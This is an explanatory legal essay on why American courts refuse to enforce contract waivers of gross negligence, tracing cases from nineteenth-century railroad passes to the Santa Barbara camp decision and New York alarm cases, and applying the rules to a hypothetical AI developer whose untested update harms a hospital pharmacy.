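# Why contracts cannot waive gross negligence, and what that implies for frontier AI liability

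## Tort duties and the contract clauses that shift them

In most American states, a contract can free a company from paying for harm it causes through ordinary carelessness, but not through gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from reasonable care. Courts refuse to enforce waivers of gross negligence on the ground of public policy, meaning that enforcement would harm the public whatever the two sides agreed. The cases behind the rule involve such things as burglar alarms, motor racing and summer camps. The rule also bears on the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they supply their models under written terms and a careless release could hurt many people.

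A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law gives a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law, which are to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.*, Justice Liu (2025), writing for the California Supreme Court, described contract law as enforcing the promises of individual parties and tort law as vindicating social policy. A waiver of tort liability is a contract term that removes some of the liability tort law would otherwise impose.

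### Duties with and without a contract

A contractual duty is owed to the other party to the contract. A tort duty is owed to a much wider group, though American courts took some time to accept this for manufacturers. The turning point was a lawsuit over a car wheel. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it. It argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer.

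In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Cardozo rejected that defence for New York's highest court. He pointed out that the dealer was the one person who would almost certainly never ride in the car. A manufacturer owes care to people other than the buyer if it knows that its product will probably be dangerous when carelessly made and that those people will use it without fresh tests. Cardozo wrote of this duty, "We have put its source in the law." The dissent preferred an older New York example, in which A builds a wagon with gross negligence and sells it to B, and it later overturns with D inside. D recovers nothing, because A's obligation to build it well "arises solely out of his contract with B".

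Cardozo's view prevailed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a company now owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

Two parties therefore cannot sign away a third party's rights. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), an employee had agreed to arbitrate disputes with a restaurant chain. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had not agreed to arbitrate, and the U.S. Supreme Court let it sue. The Court wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty," as quoted in the State Bar of Michigan's account of the case.

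### What a claimant must prove

Suppose a developer licenses an AI model to a hospital to run its pharmacy, where the model checks doses and controls the temperature of the cold store. One evening the developer sends out an update without testing it. Overnight the cold store warms up, spoiling $1 million of medicines, and the model approves a dose ten times too large, which leaves a patient with injuries that a court would value at $3 million.

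To win in negligence, the patient or the hospital has to prove four things against the developer.

- **Duty.** The developer owed the claimant reasonable care. A company that supplies a model to check doses can foresee that a bad check will injure a patient, so this is the easy part.
- **Breach.** The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of breach, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.
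- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough that the developer could reasonably have anticipated the result. If a doctor had independently ordered the same tenfold dose and the staff would have given it whatever the model did, the patient's claim against the developer fails.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises. Injury to a body or to property qualifies. Courts are less willing, the Congressional Research Service observes, to entertain negligence claims for purely financial losses such as lost revenue.

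The hospital can therefore sue in tort over the ruined medicines, but it will have more trouble recovering the income it lost while the pharmacy was shut. California courts also apply the economic loss rule, which bars one party to a contract from suing the other in tort unless it shows harm beyond the broken promise itself.

Real cases would be more complicated, since a nurse or pharmacist might also have been careless. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, an article on AI systems that monitor hospital infections, describes the division of liability among software developers, hospitals and clinicians as still legally ambiguous.

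Parties to negligence cases usually argue about breach, and the best-known test for it comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Workers from a tug adjusted the barge's lines badly, and it broke adrift with five others. A tanker's propeller then holed it. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have raised the alarm had been ashore for twenty-one hours. The court had to decide whether his absence counted as carelessness by the barge's owner.

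Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Hand put no figures on any of the three. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that an attendant must be free to go ashore at times, and he concluded that in a busy wartime port it was fair to require someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore had to absorb a third of the damage that came from the sinking.

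Suppose that, in the pharmacy example, testing the update would have cost $20,000, and an untested update had a 1 in 100 chance of a failure like the one above, which caused $4 million in total harm. P × L is then $40,000. The test would have cost half as much as the harm it was expected to prevent, so skipping it was negligent. This assumes the test would catch every such failure. If it would catch only a quarter of them, it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm for $20,000, and a reasonable developer could skip it. The formula gives only the threshold for ordinary negligence, and the threshold for gross negligence is much higher.

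### Four kinds of clause

The developer and the hospital will already have signed a contract, which may change who ends up paying. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians and health systems that adopt AI to review the liability limits, indemnification and insurance carefully. Four kinds of clause account for most of the changes in who pays.

A **release**, also called a waiver or an exculpatory clause, takes away the right to sue. The California Supreme Court's *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) quotes a typical one from a city summer camp's application form, in which a parent "releases, waives, discharges and covenants not to sue" the city over any injury, including injury from a negligent act. If the hospital has signed a release, it bears the whole cost of the spoiled medicines.

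A **liability cap** leaves the right to sue but limits the amount of damages the claimant can collect, the kind, or both. The contract in Liu's case, between a barbecue sauce brand and its manufacturer, ruled out lost profits and limited all other damages to twenty-four months of revenue. A limit on the kind of damages can be harsher than a limit on the amount. The brand claimed $6 million in lost profits and said it had suffered no other kind of loss, so the clause left it with nothing to collect. A federal trial court dismissed the suit for that reason, though Liu's court later held that such limits cannot cover wilful injury. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year for the model and the contract caps the developer's liability at two years' fees, the hospital can recover $400,000 of its $1 million.

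An **exclusive remedy** clause specifies what the party at fault must do and excludes every other remedy. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation*, Judge Fahey (2020) considered a pool of 5,337 home loans that Morgan Stanley companies had put together for investors. If a loan fell materially short of what the companies had promised about it, the investors' trustee could only require them to cure the problem or buy the loan back. Fahey distinguished this from a release because it gave the trustee a real remedy, meant to make the investors whole. How much such a remedy helps depends on the loss. Buying back a bad loan returns the money. If the hospital's contract limits it to a corrected model or a refund of one year's fee, neither would compensate it for much of the loss of a room full of medicine.

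An **indemnity** is one party's promise to cover what the other must pay to an outsider. The Santa Barbara camp form also contained one, directly below the release. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the patient still sues the developer and collects $3 million, and the developer then seeks reimbursement from the hospital. The developer remains liable to the patient either way, so the promise is worth only as much as the hospital can pay. A developer can also indemnify a hospital against patients' claims.

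The table shows who bears the $4 million if the developer was ordinarily negligent, the hospital was not at fault, and a court enforces each clause as written. In every row the patient receives the full $3 million.

| Clause in the contract | Developer pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | Nothing |
| Release | $3 million | $1 million |
| Cap of $400,000 | $3.4 million | $0.6 million |
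| Exclusive remedy (refund of $200,000) | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Indemnity from the hospital | $1 million | $3 million |
| Release and indemnity together | Nothing | $4 million |

Only the indemnity shifts the patient's $3 million, the larger part of the money in this example. A developer worried mainly about claims by injured outsiders gains little from a release.

### Losing a waiver and winning a claim

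When a court holds that a clause is unenforceable as to gross negligence, the clause still applies to other degrees of fault, and the rest of the contract remains in force.

In the Santa Barbara case, Katie Janeway, a fourteen-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy, drowned at the city's camp for children with developmental disabilities. Her mother had signed the release form. When the parents sued, the city asked the courts to end the case before trial, arguing that the release barred it. The intermediate appeal court held that the release barred a claim of ordinary negligence but not one of gross negligence. The California Supreme Court reviewed only the gross negligence holding and agreed.

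The court described that ruling as a limit on a defence. A defendant who relies on a release has to raise it and show that it is valid for the claim at hand. If the release is invalid as to gross negligence, the judge will not instruct the jury that it excuses gross negligence. The parents still had to prove gross negligence, and the evidence was mixed. The city knew that Katie had seizures, often in water, and had assigned a counselor with seizure training to watch her. Katie had a mild seizure about an hour before she drowned. The counselor sent word to a supervisor, who reported never receiving it, then watched Katie for about 45 minutes before letting her swim. Katie disappeared while the counselor looked away for no more than fifteen seconds. The appeal court thought this was enough for a trial on gross negligence, a question the Supreme Court did not decide.

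The hospital would be in the same position if it had signed a release. If a jury finds that the developer took reasonable care, the hospital loses, as it would have without a contract. If the jury finds ordinary negligence, the release still bars the claim and the hospital bears the $1 million loss. The hospital recovers only if it proves gross negligence, causation and damage. The patient signed nothing, so they need to prove only ordinary negligence.

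Even so, the hospital is better off before any verdict, because the developer can no longer end the suit just by producing the contract and has to defend how it tested the update. A judge may still dismiss a weak claim before trial, and the California court encouraged judges to do so where the evidence shows ordinary negligence at most.

### Frontier developers and dangerous capabilities

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. A model released for writing software or answering questions may also have a dangerous capability, meaning that it can give serious help with mass harm, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The developer's liability is a hard question because it is usually someone else who uses the model to cause harm.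 In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company releases a model without carefully checking how people could misuse it and without effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built otherwise. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI companies would struggle to argue this because many of them acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse. However, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and there is little if any case law on general-purpose AI models. Van der Merwe and colleagues say only that the developer's liability is plausible. Most owners of the infected machines would have no contract with the developer. A customer whose own machines the worm destroyed would have one, and if it contained a valid release, the customer would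 have to prove gross negligence to overcome it.

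## How courts came to refuse waivers of gross negligence, and their reasons

When the Santa Barbara case reached the California Supreme Court, no published California decision had upheld or struck down a waiver of gross negligence. The majority took the rule against such waivers from other states. The rule grew out of much older law on fraud, railroads and public services, and that law was inconsistent. Some nineteenth-century judges thought gross negligence too vague a category to use, and New York's highest court enforced waivers that covered it.

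### Roman pacts and railroad passes

*The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932) is an English translation of the Digest, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In one passage, the jurist Ulpian lets the parties to a contract agree on how much fault each will answer for. But he follows an earlier jurist, Celsus, in holding that an agreement to excuse fraud has no force because it is contrary to good faith. In another passage, the jurist Paulus equates gross fault with fraud. Together, these passages imply that no agreement can excuse gross fault. However, Celsus records that another jurist, Proculus, objected to equating gross fault with fraud.

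English lawyers applied a similar idea to common carriers, which are businesses that carry goods or passengers for anyone who pays. In the sixteenth century Christopher St. Germain wrote that if a carrier refused to take goods unless the owner promised not to hold him responsible for misconduct, the promise was void, as "against reason and against good manners". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this passage to support its own view in *Railroad Company v. Lockwood* (1873).

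American courts faced the question because railroads printed waivers on free passes. A Mr. Perkins got such a pass from the New York Central. Under its terms, he accepted all risk of accidents, and the company would not be liable for any injury to him, even one caused by its agents' negligence. He died in an accident that the jury blamed on a bridge the company's trackmaster had built of unsound materials. The trial judge had told the jury that the waiver did not cover negligence so gross that it amounted to fraud or crime.

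In *Perkins v. the New York Central Railroad Company* (1862), New York's highest court ordered a new trial. Selden and Smith reasoned that both sides knew railroad accidents were common, that no amount of care in hiring would keep every switch-tender and brakeman careful, and that Perkins had agreed to carry that risk in return for a free ride. His pass mentioned negligence without distinguishing degrees of it, and the court refused to add a distinction that judges had never managed to define for juries. Its one limit was that nobody could contract for permission to commit his own fraud or crime. A separate opinion would have upheld the jury's verdict on the ground that a bad bridge was the company's own negligence, not merely an employee's.

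Three years later the Illinois Supreme Court, in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Read* (1865), considered a free pass with almost the same wording. It held that the waiver protected the railroad from liability for its employees' ordinary negligence but not for their gross negligence. Most states make the same distinction today.

Lockwood, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1873, was a cattle drover. He was injured while riding a stock train from Buffalo to Albany to look after his animals, and a jury blamed the railroad's negligence. He had signed an agreement taking all the risk on himself, and he travelled on a pass that waived all claims. In theory he could have kept his rights by paying the official tariff, but it was about three times the usual charge. The railroad's freight agent testified that the company made forty or fifty of these contracts a week and had never made any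 other kind with a drover.

The Court held that a common carrier cannot waive liability to a paying passenger for any degree of negligence. It counted Lockwood as a paying passenger because his ride was part of the bargain for his cattle, and it left open whether the rule protected someone who truly rode free. The railroad had argued that the waiver should at least cover ordinary negligence, if not gross negligence, but the Court found that distinction unnecessary. In its view, a person who owed very little care and failed to give even that was grossly negligent, while a person who owed great care and fell short was slightly negligent. The adjective therefore depended on how much care the person owed, whereas in the modern definition it describes how far the person fell below the standard.

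The New York judges and the U.S. Supreme Court both distrusted degrees of negligence, but the New York judges enforced the whole waiver and the Supreme Court enforced none of it. Parliament had already intervened in England, where courts had begun to let carriers use contracts to escape liability even for gross negligence. In 1854 it passed a statute that voided railway and canal companies' conditions unless a judge found them just and reasonable.

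### California's code and the two Restatements

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which was adopted in 1872, declares contracts to be against the policy of the law if they are meant to exempt a person from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to someone else or their property, or for "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". The section does not mention gross negligence, but section 2175 bars common carriers from using an agreement to escape liability for gross negligence, fraud or wilful wrong. In 1874 the legislature repealed other provisions that had recognised and defined slight, ordinary and gross negligence.

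For the next ninety years, California judges disagreed about how section 1668 applied to negligence. Tobriner (1963), in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California*, collected their readings. A court in 1928 thought the section voided every waiver of negligence. A 1952 decision applied it only to waivers of gross negligence. A 1953 decision distinguished active from passive negligence, and a 1959 decision took "violation of law" to mean only breach of a statute. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the California Supreme Court later ruled for a cyclist who hit a pothole on a public road in Oakland. He had signed a release before the ride, but section 1668 prevented the city from using the release against a claim that the city had breached a statutory duty meant to protect public safety.

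Courts elsewhere could turn to the Restatements, summaries of American law that judges, lawyers and scholars write for the American Law Institute. The Restatements don't bind courts, but many courts follow them. Section 574 of the first Restatement of Contracts (1932) let a party bargain away liability for negligence so long as the conduct did not fall "greatly below" the legal standard of care. Section 575 ruled out waivers of wilful breach. It also prevented employers dealing with their employees, and businesses with a duty of public service, from disclaiming liability for even ordinary negligence. Washington's courts have traced their refusal to enforce waivers of gross negligence to section 574.

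The Second Restatement (1981) is narrower on this point. Under section 195, a term that exempts a party from tort liability for harm it causes intentionally or recklessly is unenforceable. The section keeps special protection for employees and for customers of public services, but it does not mention gross negligence. A court that relied on section 195 alone would therefore have no stated reason to refuse a waiver of conduct that was grossly negligent but not reckless. This makes little difference in a state such as New York, which defines gross negligence as close to recklessness, but it could decide a case in California, where the threshold is lower. The leading contract treatises, Corbin and Williston, did not follow the change, and both list gross negligence among the things a contract cannot excuse.

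### The hospital release in *Tunkl*

Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center in June 1956, in great pain and under sedation. As a condition of admission, the charitable research hospital had him sign a release from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them with care. He later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors. He died before trial, and his widow Olga continued the case. A jury found that he knew or should have known what he was signing, so the question on appeal was whether such a release was enforceable at all.

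California courts had agreed on one thing about these clauses, which was that a clause could stand only if it did not affect the public interest. Tobriner declined to define the public interest by a formula. From the earlier cases he drew six characteristics of a transaction in which a waiver fails:

1. The business is of a kind that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
2. Its service matters greatly to the public, and some people cannot practically do without it.
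3. It offers the service to anyone who asks, or to anyone who meets set standards.
4. It has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
5. It uses a standard form and does not let customers pay a reasonable extra fee to keep their protection against negligence.
6. The customer, or the customer's property, comes under its control and is exposed to its carelessness.

A contract needs only some of these characteristics to fall within the rule, and the hospital's had all six. Tobriner observed that a hospital admission room "contains no bargaining table", and he doubted that a patient there consents to take on the risk or gets anything adequate in return. The hospital argued that liability would divert research money to paying claims, and that experimental treatment has no fixed standard of care. Tobriner answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would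 reflect the fact that the treatment was experimental.

California courts later struck down releases used by landlords, child care providers, car repair shops and banks. They upheld releases used by gyms, ski resorts, race organisers and rafting companies, because these activities are optional. All of these cases concerned ordinary negligence. *Tunkl* did not settle whether a gym's release that was valid for ordinary negligence could also cover gross negligence.

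### From the kind of transaction to the conduct

The Santa Barbara case, over Katie Janeway's drowning at the city's summer camp, raised that question. The year before, Katie had needed paramedics after a seizure on the pool deck. On the day she drowned, as many as 300 other children were in the pool area. Lifeguards eventually pulled her from the bottom of the pool, and she died the next day. Her mother had signed a release printed in very small type. By its terms, the release was to be "as broad and inclusive as permitted by California law", and her mother had signed similar ones in earlier years.

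Chief Justice George, writing for the majority of the California Supreme Court, began with other states' decisions, the vast majority of which refused to enforce waivers of gross negligence. Courts in Illinois, Florida, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania had enforced such waivers in a handful of cases, nearly all about motor racing, but without discussing the general rule. In two burglar alarm cases, from New Jersey and Florida, a release also covered gross negligence, but the claim went ahead on other grounds.

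George then pointed out that the out-of-state courts were asking a different question from the one in *Tunkl*. Under *Tunkl*, a court examines the transaction, especially how necessary the service is and how unequal the bargaining was. Courts that refuse to enforce waivers of gross negligence instead examine how bad the conduct was. They hold that a contract cannot free a party from "even a minimal standard of care", however trivial the service or fair the bargain. The majority adopted this reasoning and held that public policy generally bars such waivers, which leaves room for exceptions.

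The city's best legal argument was that in 1872 the legislature had put gross negligence into section 2175 of the code, which covers carriers, but left it out of section 1668, which applies to everyone. Two justices who wrote separately found this convincing. Justice Kennard inferred that the legislature had consciously chosen not to ban all waivers of gross negligence, and she accused the majority of rewriting the statute. Justice Baxter agreed with her about that.

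The majority replied that *Tunkl* had also gone beyond the words of section 1668 when it voided waivers of ordinary negligence, which the section does not list either. If the omission of gross negligence barred the court from voiding such waivers, *Tunkl* was wrong too, and neither Kennard nor Baxter was willing to say so. This is an effective reply to them, but it does not fully justify the majority's rule, because Tobriner had presented his test as an interpretation of section 1668, which judges had been interpreting since the nineteenth century, whereas the majority in 2007 took its rule from the common law of other states.

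Kennard still agreed that this release was unenforceable as to gross negligence. She applied the six *Tunkl* factors and added that a weaker showing should be enough to make a release unenforceable when the misconduct is worse. Baxter applied the same factors and would have enforced the release in full. The table compares their analyses.

| *Tunkl* factor | Kennard | Baxter |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to regulation | Met, because the camp provided child care | Not met, because the camp ran for too few weeks to come under child care law |
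| Importance and necessity | Met, because working parents of disabled children need such programs | Not met, because this was optional recreation for three weeks a year |
| Open to the public | Met, for any child aged 7 to 14 with a qualifying disability | Technically open, but there were only 20 places |
| Bargaining advantage | Met, because the places always filled and parents could not negotiate admission | Weak, because parents could opt out of activities |
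| Standard form, no paid alternative | Met | The form was standard, but parents could ask for a flotation device or send an aide |
| Under the provider's control | Met | Weak, because a parent could have come along |

Baxter's points about choice are mostly about whether to take part in the activities, and the Janeways could have kept their daughter out of the water. But the fifth factor is about whether customers can pay more to keep the right to sue, and the Janeways did not have that option.

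The disagreement matters beyond summer camps. Under Kennard's approach, two companies that bargained as equals over an inessential service might validly waive liability for gross negligence, which the majority's approach would generally prohibit.

### The argument for the rule and the objections to it

The courts' argument has three premises. First, tort law protects the public as well as the person who signs, so the signer cannot give all of that protection away. Second, a party with a waiver for every degree of carelessness loses its reason to take care. Third, people who sign waivers do not allow for extreme carelessness when judging whether the price is fair. There are serious objections to each premise, and some matter more to the result than others.

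The oldest premise is that tort law protects the public. In *Lockwood*, the railroad argued that the terms on which one man chose to ship his cattle did not concern the public. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a carrier that imposes the same waiver on every customer in effect changes the law for all of them. The customer was "only one individual of a million" and could not hold out for better terms. The California majority likewise said that tort law maintains a reasonable standard of care in the community and places the cost of injuries on wrongdoers instead of on the community at large.

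Judges who would enforce these waivers appeal to freedom of contract. In *Bissell v. New York Central Railroad*, decided in the same year as *Perkins*, Judge Selden argued that the public already had all the protection it needed, because any passenger could refuse the special terms and pay the ordinary fare. Baxter made a related point about the camp, writing that the public also gains from waivers because they let cities and volunteer groups offer cheap programs to children. He quoted *Tunkl* itself, which said that no public policy opposes a private, voluntary transfer of risk.

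Selden's version is weak on the facts of *Lockwood*, where no drover could afford the ordinary fare. It is much stronger where the customer has a real alternative, as the *Lockwood* Court conceded. The premise is also too broad on its own, because if the public interest in careful conduct defeats private agreements, it ought to defeat waivers of ordinary negligence as well. Virginia has drawn that conclusion since 1890 and enforces no waiver of liability for future injuries. The premise alone does not explain why most states enforce waivers of ordinary negligence but not of gross negligence. The California majority found an explanation in a 1941 opinion by Justice Traynor, who called the distinction a rule of policy that attaches harsher consequences to worse conduct.

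A more practical reason is that waivers weaken the incentive to take care. The *Lockwood* Court thought the law held carriers liable for losses to give them the strongest possible motive for care. It quoted Maine's highest court, which feared that waivers would remove "the principal safeguard for the preservation of life and property" on the railroads. It also quoted a Judge Davis, who wrote that New York was already seeing more accidents as the railroads grew less vigilant under the new rule. Davis was well placed to notice, but the passage contains no figures, and railroad accidents could have risen for many other reasons.

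Supporters of enforcing waivers reply that liability to the signer is only one of several reasons to be careful. New York's judges observed in 1862 that free passengers were too few to affect how carefully a railroad ran its trains, since it remained liable to everyone who had paid. They also pointed out that an employee whose gross negligence kills someone can face criminal punishment. The law professor Joseph King argued in 1992 that volunteers do not profit from taking less care. According to the California Supreme Court's summary of his article, he would let youth organisations waive liability even for gross negligence.

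How much a waiver weakens the incentive depends on who has signed it. In the pharmacy example, a release from the hospital leaves the patient's $3 million claim in place. With a 1 in 100 chance of failure, that claim alone has an expected cost of $30,000, so the developer still has reason to pay $20,000 for the test. The incentive would disappear only if the hospital had also agreed to indemnify the developer and could afford it. But at the Santa Barbara camp, the people at risk were the campers, and the city required every family to sign a release. So the premise is strongest where a business injures only its own customers.

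It also explains better than the appeal to the public interest why the line falls at gross negligence. A business that can waive only ordinary negligence still has a reason to take basic precautions, but if it can waive gross negligence too, it may have no legal reason, as far as its customers are concerned, to take any.

King also complained that gross negligence and recklessness "lack clear parameters". The same worry led the New York judges to enforce Perkins's waiver in full. The city and its supporters added that judges would be unable to dismiss weak cases before trial. The majority replied that California statutes already used gross negligence to decide whether a nurse who stops at an accident, or a bystander who gives CPR, loses legal protection. It saw no sign that this had confused juries or allowed weak suits to survive. Washington, Massachusetts and Nebraska had also applied the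 rule to waivers, using much the same definition of gross negligence as California.

The remaining premise is that signers may not fully understand what they are giving up. The *Lockwood* Court observed that shippers often signed without knowing what the paper contained, and Tobriner doubted that a hospital patient receives a fair price for the risk he takes on. The trial judge in *Perkins* thought the parties to a free pass had not had criminal or fraudulent carelessness in mind. The premise has some force, because a parent may have a rough idea of how often children get hurt at camps but has little means of telling whether this camp is one of the few where nobody is watching the pool.

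Selden and Smith thought, on the contrary, that Perkins had knowingly accepted a fair and insurable risk in return for a free ride. Baxter similarly found no evidence that the camp release was outside the Janeways' reasonable expectations. The law professor Robert Heidt went further in 2004 and argued, by the California Supreme Court's account, that courts should enforce waivers of gross negligence and even recklessness in sport, and routinely dismiss the suits without inquiring further into how the injury happened. His position is hard to reject for an experienced climber or racing driver, who may know the dangers better than the organiser does.

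This is the weakest premise, because no judge on either side offered evidence of what people think when they sign. The rule depends mainly on the other claims, about the public interest and incentives. The California majority did not ask whether Katie's mother had understood the release or what the camp would have cost without it. Under its reasoning, a waiver of gross negligence generally fails even if the signer read every word and received a discount.

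### Whether services disappeared

The city's allies warned the court that refusing to enforce these waivers would destroy whole industries. NASCAR, the stock car racing body, predicted that the public would lose the chance to watch races. Two gym chains, Bally Total Fitness and 24 Hour Fitness, warned that the damage would be irreversible, and a trade association predicted that health clubs would become "a thing of the past". The Sierra Club and associations of California cities and counties gave milder warnings.

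The majority looked for evidence in states that void certain waivers of ordinary negligence, which is far more common than gross negligence. If losing a waiver's protection closes businesses, the effect should appear there first. The court asked both sides for further briefs about six such states and a New York statute that covers gyms and places of recreation. The defendants conceded that they had found no empirical evidence that services had shrunk.

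The California Supreme Court also had its reference librarians search for recreational programs for children with developmental disabilities in four states. In three of them, Utah, Virginia and Washington, a release for such a program would not have been enforceable even for ordinary negligence. The court compared the number of camps with census estimates of the number of people with a mental disability.

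| State | Release valid for ordinary negligence | Camps found | People with a mental disability per camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, according to the appeal court in this case | 92 | 18,000 |
| Utah | No | 6 | 19,500 |
| Virginia | No | 21 | 16,500 |
| Washington | No | 16 | 18,000 |

For racing and fitness, it relied on simpler counts. Of 31 major speedways affiliated with NASCAR in the United States and Mexico, two were in Virginia and one was in New York. Bally, which had predicted disaster, ran seven fitness clubs in Virginia and 36 in New York. In 2002 Virginia had more than 750 fitness and recreational sports centres, and New York had more than 1,800. Virginia also hosted at least 60 triathlons and similar races in 2006, fourteen years after its highest court refused to enforce a triathlete's release.

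The camp ratios seem to rest on too high an estimate of the number of disabled children, a problem the court did not mention. The court said the estimate covered children aged five to fifteen, but 92 camps at one per 18,000 implies nearly 1.7 million disabled children in California, more than a quarter of everyone in the state of that age. Most likely, someone applied a disability rate for children to the whole population. If the same mistake affects all four states, the comparison between them is more reliable than the ratios themselves, although correcting it would make Utah look somewhat worse because its population is unusually young. Utah's figure also depends heavily on the exact number of camps. One more would have lowered it to about 16,700 people per camp, and one fewer would have raised it to 23,400.

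The counts also describe a single moment. They do not show how many camps or gyms each state would have had under a different rule, or whether the existing ones charged more, carried more insurance or dropped their riskier activities. The court gave no California figure for fitness centres to compare with those for Virginia and New York. Baxter worried in particular about whether cities could still buy affordable insurance, which cannot be determined from a count of camps. Heidt, although he favoured enforcing waivers, had conceded that activities disappear for so many reasons that nobody can confidently blame liability.

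The figures can refute a prediction that such programs would disappear, because Virginia had refused to enforce any such release for more than a century and still had speedways, gyms and camps for disabled children. They are much less useful against the city's more modest claim that programs would become fewer and more expensive. The majority did not regard the camp data as dispositive and said only that the data did not support the warnings. It added that any industry that believed its survival depended on waiving gross negligence could take that case to the legislature.

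## What counts as gross negligence

Once a court holds that a release cannot cover gross negligence, the customer's claim depends on how bad the other side's conduct was, which states measure differently. California courts ask how far the conduct fell below the ordinary standard of care. New York courts, at least when a business wants to escape a liability limit it agreed to, ask whether the conduct came close to deliberate wrongdoing. The same facts can therefore defeat a waiver in one state and not in the other.

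### Four degrees of fault

The California Supreme Court defined most of the terms in the Santa Barbara case. Ordinary negligence is a lack of reasonable care. Conduct is grossly negligent if it shows a "want of even scant care" or is an extreme departure from ordinary standards. A reckless person may not want to hurt anyone, but deliberately does something so unreasonable and dangerous that he knows, or should know, that harm is highly probable. A person who commits a wilful injury means to cause the harm.

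On these definitions, gross negligence depends on how poor the conduct was, while recklessness depends on how likely the harm was. Someone can be grossly negligent without having thought about the risk, and even if the harm was unlikely. In the pharmacy example, an untested update had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious failure, which is not "highly probable", so the developer would have a good defence to an accusation of recklessness in California. Its defence to gross negligence would be weaker, because sending untested software to a hospital pharmacy may be an extreme departure from what competent developers do.

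The table applies the four terms to different versions of that update.

| What the developer did | Likely label in California |
|---|---|
| Tested the update but missed a fault that a reasonable developer would have found | Ordinary negligence |
| Sent out the update with no test at all | Gross negligence, if a jury agrees that this was an extreme departure |
| Saw the cold store fail in nine test runs out of ten and sent out the update anyway | Recklessness |
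| Sent out the update in order to spoil the hospital's medicines | Wilful injury |

In California, a release from the hospital would protect the developer only in the first row. But the court acknowledged that some states equate gross negligence with recklessness. In those states the release would probably also protect the developer in the second row, and the hospital would bear the loss even though nobody had tested the software.

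### The New York alarm cases

New York courts developed their stricter test mainly in lawsuits against alarm companies, whose contracts often limit damages to a few hundred dollars. The leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992), began with a confused telephone call. Holmes Protection monitored the fire alarms in a 42-storey Manhattan skyscraper and had to pass any signal to the fire department. On a Saturday in April 1985, someone at the building asked Holmes to suspend the service during some work. Holmes restored the service that night, as it normally did.

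On Monday morning the building's chief engineer, who did not know this, called to have the service restored. Holmes's dispatcher was allegedly an untrained and inexperienced substitute. He understood the request at first, but the engineer kept saying that he would "activate" the system, and the dispatcher concluded, without asking, that the engineer wanted it switched off. Seven to nine minutes later, fire signals began to arrive from the building, where a fire had started on the 28th floor. The dispatcher ignored them because he thought the system was out of service. Other people reported the fire to the fire department some minutes after Holmes received the first signals.

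The owner sued Holmes and several other companies for more than $7 million, arguing that a small fire had spread because of the delay. Its contract with Holmes excluded liability for negligence. Another clause limited damages to $250 or a tenth of the annual charge, whichever was less. The trial judge called the episode a "misadventure" caused by miscommunication and dismissed the owner's claims against Holmes. Two higher courts disagreed and held that a jury could find gross negligence.

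A New York claimant does not have to prove that the defendant knew harm was coming. In *Sommer*, the court required conduct that "smacks of" intentional wrongdoing or shows reckless indifference to the rights of others, and it thought a jury might find that the dispatcher's conduct met this standard. He did not know that the building was on fire, but he knew that fire signals were coming from a skyscraper and could have cleared up his confusion by asking the engineer one more question.

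On the same day, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected a fur dealer's claim in *David Gutter Furs v. Jewelers Protection Services*. Burglars had stolen the dealer's furs at night, and the alarm had not sounded. An expert said the alarm company should have installed two motion detectors on each level instead of one, added a shock sensor, found out how the dealer would arrange the stock, and inspected the premises after the dealer moved in. The court held that these omissions, even together, did not show reckless indifference, and enforced the contract.

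A year later the same alarm company won again. In *Colnaghi, U.S.A. v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), it had failed to wire a skylight at an art gallery. The gallery argued that the skylight was a likely way in for burglars and that the system was "far below professional standards". A lower appeal court let the claim go forward, but the New York Court of Appeals reversed that decision. It accepted that the omission might amount to negligence, or even to "'gross negligence' as used elsewhere", but held that it was not reckless enough to defeat the contract.

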